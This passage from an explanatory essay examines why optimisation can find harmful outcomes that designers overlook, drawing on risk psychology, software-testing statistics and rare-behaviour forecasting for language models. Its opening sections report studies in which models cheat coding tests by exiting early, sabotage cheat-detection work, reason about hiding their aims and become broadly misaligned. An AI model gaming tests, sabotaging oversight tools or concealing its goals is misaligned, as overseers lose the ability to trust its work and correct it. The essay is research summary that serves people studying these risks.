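In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did so about a fifth of the time. The alarming answers went away when the researchers kept the same code in the training examples but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

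Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found something similar with rewards in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where these tricks worked. One trick was to make the program exit early with a signal that the test software treated as success.

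The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It cooperated with malicious users and sometimes reasoned about hiding its aims. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

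The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human text to associate unauthorised cheating with other bad conduct, and the instruction broke that association.

Counting possible aims gives no reason to expect that result, because the tasks and the successful tricks were the same in both versions, and good aims were just as small a share of all possible aims. The difference was what cheating meant to a model that had already read a great deal about people who cheat. The experiments also show how often the problem appears, a condition under which it appears, and a way to reduce it, which counting could not.

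These results are evidence that an ordinary flaw in the score can lead training to produce a harmful model. Evaluator exploits like those in automated program search can be the start of the problem, because a model that cheats well may also have other tendencies that the score doesn't measure. But MacDiarmid and colleagues chose tasks where cheating was possible and told the model how to do it, so their 12% figure is not an estimate of how often normal training goes wrong. The misbehaviour was also easy to find, so it is weak evidence about schemers that nobody could detect.

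### When the trained model does the searching

Whether a model's aims are good or bad is a separate question from whether it searches through many plans before acting. Hubinger and others have argued that training will favour models that search, because a short procedure for finding good actions can replace a long list of what to do in every situation. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) objects that such a procedure is shorter to describe but takes more computation to run, so a network that must answer in a fixed number of steps may do better with a collection of rules of thumb.

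In a reply to a comment, the post's author contrasted AlphaZero, which in its full form examines tens of thousands of positions before it chooses a move, with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level. The author thinks AlphaStar very probably doesn't compare many possibilities before it acts. If so, a system can perform well without a large search over plans.

In another comment, John Wentworth argued that the post had described search too narrowly. People usually break a problem into parts and use analogies, and rarely list thousands of actions. He counts any general method for solving many kinds of problem as search. The disagreement is partly about the word, but it also affects how search pressure is measured. A model that considers five sensible plans exerts very little search pressure if only the candidates are counted, yet its rules of thumb may already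 have led it to an extreme part of the space.

The fixed computing budget is also a weaker objection than it was in 2022, because language models now often reason at length before answering, and people run them in programs that generate many attempts and pick one. Such a system can search over plans even if gradient descent did not build a search procedure into the network.

Belrose and Pope describe a hospital that asks a language model for N plans for an operation. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital uses the plan with the lowest estimate. Belrose and Pope argue that even with a very large N, the chosen plan wouldn't be to blackmail the hospital or hack the classifier, because those plans don't look like the safe plans in the classifier's training data. It would more likely be something like cleaning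 the operating room constantly and never operating.

This is a good argument against assuming that a search over plans will turn into scheming, because the harm comes from a mistake in the classifier and doesn't require the system to have a hidden aim. But a patient who needs surgery and gets only a very clean room is still in serious danger, and the plan is a clear example of an unforeseen maximum.

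The number of plans matters in this search even if it hardly matters in training. If the language model proposes endless cleaning once in a million plans and the classifier always rates it safest, the chance of choosing it is one in 100,000 with ten plans per patient and 63% with a million, using the same language model and classifier.

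## Why people do not imagine the bad designs

The hospital's staff could have ruled out endless cleaning before the search began if any of them had thought of it. The fifth premise is that designers neither foresee a harmful design nor catch it before use. Perhaps nobody thinks of the plan, or somebody does but decides that no sensible classifier would rate it safest. The surgeons might also read the plan and approve it because it is 40 pages long and they don't notice that it leaves no time to operate.

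The remedies differ too. A longer list of hazards may help people who never thought of a plan, but it does little for people who thought of it and dismissed it, or who wouldn't recognise its danger if they saw it.

### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich* if people can't search it well enough to find all the best strategies and can't easily prove from its known rules that some outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe is not rich, because even a perfect player can only draw against somebody who knows the basic strategies.

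Chess has a huge number of positions, but as long as it is only a set of rules, every option is a legal move. When two people play it in a room, one of them could also annoy the other, bribe the referee, drug the opponent's drink or switch the pieces when nobody is looking. Yudkowsky argues that almost all real problems are like the game in the room, because nearly everything in them affects something else. Layzell's circuits, which picked up radio waves from nearby computers, show that this can be true even of ten transistors on a laboratory bench.

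An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't foresee the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well by making them. People could still predict that Deep Blue would usually win. Similarly, people can often predict that a search will find a high-scoring solution without knowing what that solution will be, which is reassuring only if the score measures what they want.

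An agent can surprise people without being cleverer than they are. According to Arbital, it may just be searching a part of the space that people find difficult, and this may be true of most anecdotes about surprising algorithms. This explanation is more relevant to blind search, since Krcah's toppling poles had no intelligence.

*Strong* uncontainability is the further claim that people wouldn't recognise the strategy as a good one even if they saw it. Arbital's example is people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they don't know the physics that makes it work. Inspecting such a design before using it would offer them little protection.

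People could understand most of the surprising designs once they examined them. Dantzig understood what was wrong with 200 bouillon cubes as soon as he tasted four, and people could spot many of the failed robots from a short video. Thompson's circuit was a partial exception, since he could see that it needed a cell with no connected output but could only suggest why. People can also use domain knowledge to rule out some results without imagining the strategies that might be tried. For example, no chemical process will turn lead into gold. Strong uncontainability is therefore mainly a concern about systems that know much more than their inspectors, and the evidence for the fifth premise has to come mostly from options that people would have understood if they had thought of them.

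### Options the mind skips

Yudkowsky offers an explanation for such oversights in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Read the Sequences). He wanted to explain why biologists who expected predators to restrain their breeding had not considered cannibalism. When Wade selected beetles for small populations, cannibalism increased.

He describes the brain as a search process that produces options the person would rank highly. Suppose a tribe expects to run short of food. Somebody might suggest that each couple have only one child, but nobody would suggest that everyone hop on one leg, or that couples have as many children as possible and eat each other's children. People can see what is wrong with these last two ideas once they hear them, but an efficient brain doesn't produce them, because there are far too many bad options to consider.

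People call a design bad when it ranks low by their own preferences. Another process ranks the options differently, so the option it ranks highest may be one that a human mind would never produce. Yudkowsky defines optimism as ranking the possibilities by one's own preferences, picking a good one and somehow ending up predicting it. He thinks people find the supporting reasons afterwards. Someone who hears that evolution doesn't work like a person will usually find a new reason why evolution should still reach the same answer.

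This is a plausible hypothesis rather than established psychology. Yudkowsky argues from examples and reports no experiment. Some independent evidence supports the idea that people's values affect which options they consider. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), Phillips and Cushman found that people who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than people who had time to think. But that experiment concerned what people can do, not what an evolutionary process or a computer will do.

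A simpler explanation is that people overlook unfamiliar options, whether or not they would like them. Dantzig may have missed the bouillon diet because nobody eats that way, and Schmidhuber may have missed the encryption device because nobody had a reason to build one. Unfamiliarity also explains pleasant surprises, which Yudkowsky's account doesn't. Krenn didn't think of a ten-dimensional arrangement, though he would have been delighted to. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to compare how often people overlook welcome and unwelcome options that are equally unfamiliar.

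### The fault tree with missing branches

Engineers use fault trees to list the ways a system could fail, with a branch for each type of cause. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people would notice that large parts were missing from a fault tree for a car that fails to start.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which 93 students saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), plus a seventh category for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each. Two smaller groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Failures from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so estimates for that category should have risen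 by the amount the first group had assigned to those branches.

| Who judged, and what was missing | People | "Other" if they had noticed | "Other" as they judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 29 | 47% | 14% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 26 | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 16 | 44% | 22% |

The second group attributed 23% of the failures to causes not on its tree, less than the 26% that the students with the full tree had attributed to the battery alone.

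The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. The figure they should have reached comes from 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics did somewhat better. With the same branches missing, they moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with about 16% for the students. Experience seems to have helped, though the groups were too small to say how much, and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing from a tree about their own trade.

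In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. An incomplete hazard analysis may therefore be more reassuring than a complete one.

These results have two other possible explanations. The instructions described the tree as showing the "major deficiencies" that stop a car from starting, so people who trusted them could reasonably conclude that anything missing was minor. People may also have been unsure where a cause belonged and counted a corroded cable, for example, under one of the remaining branches instead of "other". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested both against the original explanation, that people judge a category by how easily examples come to mind. Its experiment varied how believable the cover story was and separately measured which causes people could think of and where they put them. The paper identified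 biased recall as a broad threat to such estimates, with ambiguity adding to the problem.

Another proposal is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports this tendency in the judgements that analysts collect from experts. It can't be the whole explanation here, because each incomplete tree had four categories, so people would have started "other" at 25%. Adjusting part of the way towards 47% or 61% would have taken them above 25%, but all three groups finished below it.

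The experiment is good evidence that people forget causes they already know about, such as a flat battery, which every driver has heard of. It is less direct evidence about designs that nobody has ever seen. Those should be harder to think of than a flat battery, so the experiment probably understates the problem, but this is an inference because the researchers did not measure it.

### Unpacking a category

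Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like these with support theory, which they set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. *Support for Support Theory?* gives the formula for the judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than an alternative A:

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is the support for a description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Suppose a driver's support is 3 for a flat battery and 1 for "anything else". The driver then gives "anything else" a probability of 1/4. If a friend splits that category into the starter, the ignition and anything else, and each has a support of 1, their combined probability rises to 3/6, or one half, even though the driver has learned nothing new about the car. Tversky and Koehler call splitting a category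 in this way *unpacking*.

Doctors show the same effect. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them judged the probability of two named illnesses and of "none of the above". The other half saw three more illnesses on the list, including appendicitis. The doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, while those with the long list gave the three added illnesses and "none of the above" 69% in total. The short list also made the illnesses on it look more likely. For example, doctors gave gastroenteritis an average probability of 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

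In another test, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. The physicians gave too much weight to the outcome they were asked about and too little to those the question didn't mention.

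Redelmeier and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the physicians took the question as a hint that the outcome was a real possibility. First, the physicians knew their colleagues were judging other outcomes. Second, the researchers asked 149 medical students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, and the answers added up to 99%, as support theory predicts. A general habit of overrating whatever the question mentions would have pushed the total above 100%.

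The effect has held up fairly well. *Medicine in words and numbers* found it in all three of its medical cases. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated a related set of experiments with 603 people. In one, people judge how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, or that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday. These are the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. Most of the original findings on probability judgements replicated, with smaller effects. One of the weather-style questions did not replicate, and neither did the only experiment in which people made a choice instead of an estimate.

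It is therefore less certain that unpacking changes what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a patient with a fever and headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, 20% recommended a brain scan, and when it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32% did. But *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) found that unpacking raised people's estimates of a journey's carbon emissions without directly affecting their willingness to switch from flying to the train.

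### Possibilities that people dismiss

People also wrongly rule out possibilities they have thought of. Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of a million to one, they were right only 90% of the time. Similarly, when people choose a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20–50% of the time instead of 2%.

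Experts do this too. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it failed, and each gave a range that they thought had an even chance of containing the correct height. None of the seven ranges contained it. The Teton Dam's engineers found many serious problems during construction and were certain they had solved them, but the dam collapsed in 1976. About one in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, yet engineers at the time typically didn't calculate the probability of failure.

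Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, explains why experience may not correct this. Experts learn to judge a type of problem well by seeing many examples and finding out which of their answers were right. An engineer who says a product will fail less than once in a billion hours can't have learned to judge this by watching similar products, because failures that rare provide almost no feedback. Strigini thinks it more reasonable to trust an expert who says a system won't be reliable enough, since the expert may well have seen such systems fail.

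He also expects experts to be fairly good at finding errors present in a design, because they recognise the signs, but much worse at noticing that something is missing. He bases this on the psychology literature, not on new measurements, and warns that his sources lean towards a pessimistic view of human judgement.

### Hindsight

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how predictable it was. Anyone who already knows that the household ended up with a packet of salt will find it hard to believe that they would have failed to foresee it.

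Fischhoff showed in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) that people judge an outcome to be more likely when they know it happened. Participants read a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and judged the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those who had not been told the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34%. Those whose description included an added line saying that the British had won gave it 57%.

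Many readers therefore find the designers in these stories more foolish than they were, and underrate their own chances of making the same mistake. But the bias doesn't show that any particular failure was unforeseeable. A fair test needs predictions that people wrote down before seeing the result. Most collections of anecdotes lack these, though the biologists who expected predators to restrain their breeding did publish theirs in advance.

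### Drug designers who had not considered misuse

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described their own oversight in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Some of them worked at a small company that used computers to search for new medicines, and they had long used software to predict which molecules would be toxic so that they could avoid them. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked them how somebody might misuse this technology. They wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us."

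The researchers then tried it as a computer exercise. In less than six hours, their search proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and a prediction doesn't show that a molecule would be as toxic as predicted or that anyone could produce it.

The harmful candidates had been in the space throughout the company's earlier work, but its usual score steered the search away from them. Misusing the software in this way would have taken a person with bad intentions. The case is useful because the researchers were experts on toxicity, dealt with the relevant facts every day and understood the danger quickly once somebody asked. They had never asked themselves the question, and more skill at judging molecules would not have corrected that. This is a single case, though, and researchers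 who had thought about misuse from the start would have had less reason to write such an article.

### Dangers that people overrate

People's imaginations also fail in the other direction. When Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from 41 causes, they estimated 183 deaths from botulism, where the statistics showed two, and 564 from tornadoes instead of 99. They estimated 1,476 deaths from diabetes instead of almost 39,000. The exact estimates depended on which death toll people heard first, but people generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The overestimated causes tended to be dramatic, and newspapers reported them far more often.

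Talking about a remote danger can make it seem likely. In the 1970s, leading scientists said publicly that newly created organisms might escape from genetics laboratories. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and people began to discuss hypothetical dangers as if they were real. An engineer who explains all the unlikely ways buried nuclear waste could leak may have the same effect on an audience that hadn't known there were so many.

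Listing more outcomes usually raises the total estimate, even when it was not too low to begin with, so unpacking can make an estimate worse. The physicians in Tel Aviv gave each of the four outcomes a higher probability than published studies of such patients supported.

Critics of the wider argument can fairly use this evidence. Tiny molecular smiley faces and flooded workplaces are vivid examples, and people who have read about them may overestimate the chance of similar outcomes. Being able to describe a disaster is very weak evidence that a search will produce it.

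But people can overrate the dangers they have heard of and still miss others, so this evidence doesn't refute the fifth premise. Both errors come from judging by what comes to mind. A design that nobody has considered has never been in a newspaper, so its dangers are the kind people underrate. The evidence does suggest that designers who worry a lot may still worry about the wrong things.

### Remedies and their measured effects

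In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future* (1989) by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. Their participants gave fuller explanations for events they took as certain, but the experiments didn't test whether the reasons were correct.

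Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 people assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but it doesn't show that they found the plan's real weaknesses, since convincing but mistaken objections could lower it just as much.

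Slovic and colleagues report that people gave a branch of the fault tree about the right weight once it was named, and that adding detail to the branch made little difference. A team doing structured hazard analysis with limited time should therefore gain more from looking for missing categories than from describing the existing ones at length. Splitting one branch into two raised the failures people attributed to it by about 30%, so two designers who draw the branches differently could reach different conclusions about the same risk.

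Printing probabilities beside each hazard may undo some of the benefit. In the Unlikelihood Effect, people who see the small probability of each route to an outcome judge the outcome less likely than people who see only the total. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) found in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers caused much of the effect. A pie chart reduced the effect from 0.70 standard deviations to 0.23, and the effect disappeared in a version that included a maths problem. It seems to come mostly from mistaken arithmetic, so analysts can largely avoid it by adding up the probabilities for their readers.

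The evidence that outside reviewers help comes mainly from individual cases. A stranger on Twitter found the fault in Sakana AI's kernels, the tokamak's operators objected to the strain on their machine, and conference organisers asked Urbina and colleagues the question they had never asked themselves. These cases show that outsiders sometimes notice what insiders miss, but not how often. Outside review can also fail. The car mechanics had relevant experience and were seeing the fault tree for the first time, yet they still failed to account for most of what was missing from it.

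Designers can also ask a language model to list hazards, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on one engineer's memory. A model trained on texts about nutrition would surely have listed salt as a hazard for Dantzig. It is less clear whether it would have listed Layzell's radio before anyone had written about such a circuit. A convincing test would have to use failures that could not have been in the model's training data, and count how many of them it listed.

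## Estimating the chance of failures nobody has listed

Even a good list of hazards doesn't show how much is missing from it, but people can sometimes estimate how likely they are to encounter a failure they have never thought of. Software testers have worked on this problem for decades, because they have to release programs after trying only a tiny fraction of what users might do with them.

### Testing some of the inputs

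A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, and most programs take much more input than that. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Testers also struggle to generalise from the inputs they do try. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) recounts an explanation by the computer scientist John Rushby. Engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points and predict the rest because it responds gradually to changes in load, but a program can handle one input perfectly and crash on the next.

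Testers partly make up for this by trying many inputs. A *fuzzer* generates huge numbers of inputs, and testers run the software on each one and watch for crashes. They still have to decide when to stop. Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so individual security researchers decided, mostly from experience.

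Testers can also choose inputs systematically. In a study published in 2004, Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo counted how many parameters had to take particular values at once to trigger each recorded software failure. In a NASA database system, a single parameter value was enough for 67% of the failures, two were enough for 93% and three for 98%. For a web browser, the figures were 29%, 76% and 95%. None of the failures they analysed needed more than six parameters.

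A few tests can cover many small combinations of settings. Suppose a program has 25 on-off settings. There are 33 million combinations of all 25, but eight well-chosen tests include every pair of settings in all four of its combinations. If most failures need only two settings, those eight tests will trigger most of them. Systematic testing can therefore find many of the failures in a space too large to search exhaustively.

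The finding is less reassuring about the top-scoring result of a search. A shopping list is dangerous only if all 20 of the real foods are missing. That is an interaction between 20 choices, so eight tests chosen to cover pairs would include such a list only by chance. The faults that users find and programmers diagnose may also be simpler than average. Russell described how a search can push many unscored variables to their extremes at once, and such a search can reach combinations that ordinary users never would.

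Systematic testing is more useful on the scoring code. GenProg got a perfect score for a sorting program that returned an empty list, a fault that testing the scoring code on an empty list would have revealed beforehand. Before a large search, a team can, with little effort, test the scoring code on every extreme value, and every pair of extreme values, that a candidate might produce.

### What a run of clean trials proves

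Suppose a team tests n candidates drawn independently at random and finds no failures. If a share p of all candidates fail, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for a search that misses every harmful candidate. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

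because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. The team doesn't have to imagine the failures in advance, but it does have to recognise one when it happens.

The bound offers less assurance about a planned search than it seems to. If the failure rate were 3/n, another n random draws would have a 95% chance of including a failure. A thousand clean candidates therefore can't rule out a 95% chance of a failure in the next thousand. To be 95% confident that a random search of N candidates has at most a 1% chance of including a failure, a team needs about 300 × N clean trials. Few teams could run that many, since checking a candidate carefully usually takes far more work than scoring it.

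### Counting what has appeared only once

A second estimate uses more of what happened in the trials. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked on it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Suppose an ecologist catches 1,000 insects in a forest and finds 40 species that appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is

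f₁/n = 40/1,000 = 4%

where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. The reasoning is simple. Any of the 1,000 insects could have been the last one caught, and it would have been a new species at that point only if no other insect in the sample shared its species. This is true of 40 of them.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this to fuzzing. Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. Each input corresponded to an insect, and its species was the path it took through the program and whether the program crashed.

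| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Since any crash would count as a new species, the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it produces something new. Böhme argues that testers can therefore answer Dijkstra by showing, with a certain likelihood, that bugs are absent. The estimate also helps them decide whether to continue testing. AFL normally displays the time since it last found a new path, but that figure fluctuates widely. It was 18 minutes at 12 hours and 31 seconds at 24 hours, when new paths had become much rarer.

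For crashes alone, the 3/n rule would give a bound about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing estimate at 24 hours. But that rule works only for failures that somebody can recognise. Good–Turing only requires people to tell one kind of behaviour from another, so it also covers new behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. A team about to run a search could sort a sample of high-scoring candidates into types and count the types that appear only once. If there are many, the team has seen little of what the search can produce.

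Böhme also estimated how many paths were still missing, with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. It was 70 after 12 hours, which gives an estimate of about 1,430 missing paths, and 42 after 24 hours, which gives about 110. After a week, the fuzzer had found about 450 more paths than at 12 hours and 300 more than at 24. The first estimate was therefore about three times too high and the second about three times too low. In Böhme's wider test, which covered six programs and more than eight months of computing time, errors were reasonably small overall, but a single estimate can still be off by a factor of three.

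Such counts also leave out some failures. Böhme points out that a fuzzer may trigger a security hole without anyone noticing, because the tools detect only certain kinds of failure. There are other failures the fuzzer can't trigger. If an Android app breaks only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate doesn't cover that fault.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the comparison with ecology altogether. It argues that testers often can't tell whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and that a program's outputs lack the required statistical independence. Counting paths largely avoids the first problem, because software can tell two paths apart automatically, but the second problem is more serious.

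Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show how wrong the Good–Turing estimate can be when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths. In their example, only four pieces of code have appeared exactly once after 99 runs. The hundredth run enters a new part of the program and passes through about a thousand new pieces, one after another. The estimate rises to 1,021/100, or 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a piece seen only once. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's.

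### Why the estimates fail under search

Both 3/n and Good–Turing assume that future cases will come from the same source as past ones. A guided search breaks this assumption by using what it has found to look in more promising places, so a kind of candidate that was very rare at the start may be common later.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied this problem in fuzzers that build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Such a fuzzer becomes more likely to find a particular error as it runs, an effect they call adaptive bias, so the usual estimators systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper introduces new estimators that account for the bias.

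Lee and Böhme later found that Good–Turing gives estimates that are too high. Both findings can hold because the two errors have different causes. Guidance makes future discoveries more likely than you would expect from past ones, while dependence makes a single discovery look like hundreds. Testers can't assume that the two errors will cancel out.

Searching for a design makes the problem worse because people use the highest-scoring candidate, which is very unlike a typical one. Suppose the household checks 10,000 random shopping lists before letting a computer choose one. There is a 99% chance that none of them is among the 31 dangerous ones, so the household would usually conclude, correctly, that at most 0.03% of lists are dangerous. But the hill-climber will still return the packet of salt every time.

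A team can avoid part of this mistake by treating each complete search as one trial. If it runs 300 searches on similar problems, inspects every winner and finds nothing wrong, the 3/n bound on the failure rate of the whole procedure is about 1% per search. This bound holds however the search works, as long as the next search is like the earlier ones.

A bound estimated from past searches may not hold for a search with a larger budget. In the earlier worked example, where one candidate in 100,000 is a disaster, a team that runs 300 searches of 300 candidates each has a 41% chance of seeing no disasters. If it sees none, its 1% bound on the chance of a disaster per search would be correct, since the true rate is 0.3%. But if it then runs one search of 100,000 candidates, the chance of a disaster is 63%. A team that wants to scale up needs a way to extrapolate from smaller searches to larger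 ones.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language model developers face this problem when they test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast the model's behavior at the larger scale.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer, so a clean test can hide a real difference between a query that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour. They convert it to a score,

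ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the highest scores should grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. If the line continues, the worst of 10,000 will have a probability of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. A developer could forecast this without having observed a single harmful answer.

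To test the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all designed to get instructions for making the substance. They then used small samples of queries to forecast the results for larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

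The new method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of its misses must have been large. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. The lower rate matters because an underestimate can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

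Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. These forecasts were also fairly accurate, but a choice between two written answers may be weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

The method accounts for a change of scale, which 3/n can't. But the larger sets only contained more queries of the same kind. The researchers didn't study users who adapt their queries to the model's answers, and they name this as a limitation. Such a user is running a guided search, so the risk could be much higher than the forecast. The tests also covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas going from a few thousand to billions is a millionfold increase.

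Other researchers try to measure the rarest events directly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI estimates how common a behaviour is by simulating real use, and that these estimates become imprecise once the behaviour is rare enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead alters a model's internal workings to make an unsafe version that produces harmful answers far more often. It then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the original once in a million, harmful answers get a weight of about 1/10,000 on average. A few thousand samples can then give an estimate that would otherwise require millions.

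In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event is as likely as nine successive one-in-ten events. Their program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing a chosen word, varies them, and repeats the process until some states produce the word. Multiplying together the fraction of states kept in each round gives the final probability.

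They tested this on small models with one to four layers, using words that the model would output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Some earlier methods, which searched through input texts, often found no example and so gave an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu argue that the best choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, and that someone checking for catastrophic risks may prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

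All three methods apply only to behaviours that somebody has named. A developer can use them to forecast how often a model will give instructions for a known poison, but not how often it will cause a harm nobody has thought of. In a design search, a team could use them once it has listed a hazard. It could measure how close the best candidates in small searches come to that hazard, and stop if the trend would reach it at the planned budget.

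### Possibilities that nobody has in mind

Philosophers and economists use the term *unawareness* for not having thought of a possibility. Before Dantzig ran his program, for example, he had not thought of the bouillon diet, so he had not assigned it any probability.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could discuss the probability that someone would invent it, because describing the wheel would have meant inventing it. Milton Friedman took the opposite view, writing that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. That may be a useful simplification for describing markets, but it doesn't help a designer deal with events nobody has conceived.

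One response is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that something not on the list is true. An engineer might give a data error 60%, a missing constraint 30% and "something else" 10%. The percentages then add up to 100 even if the list is incomplete. But to update these probabilities by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives, the engineer needs to know how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and nobody can work that out for a hypothesis that covers everything unstated.

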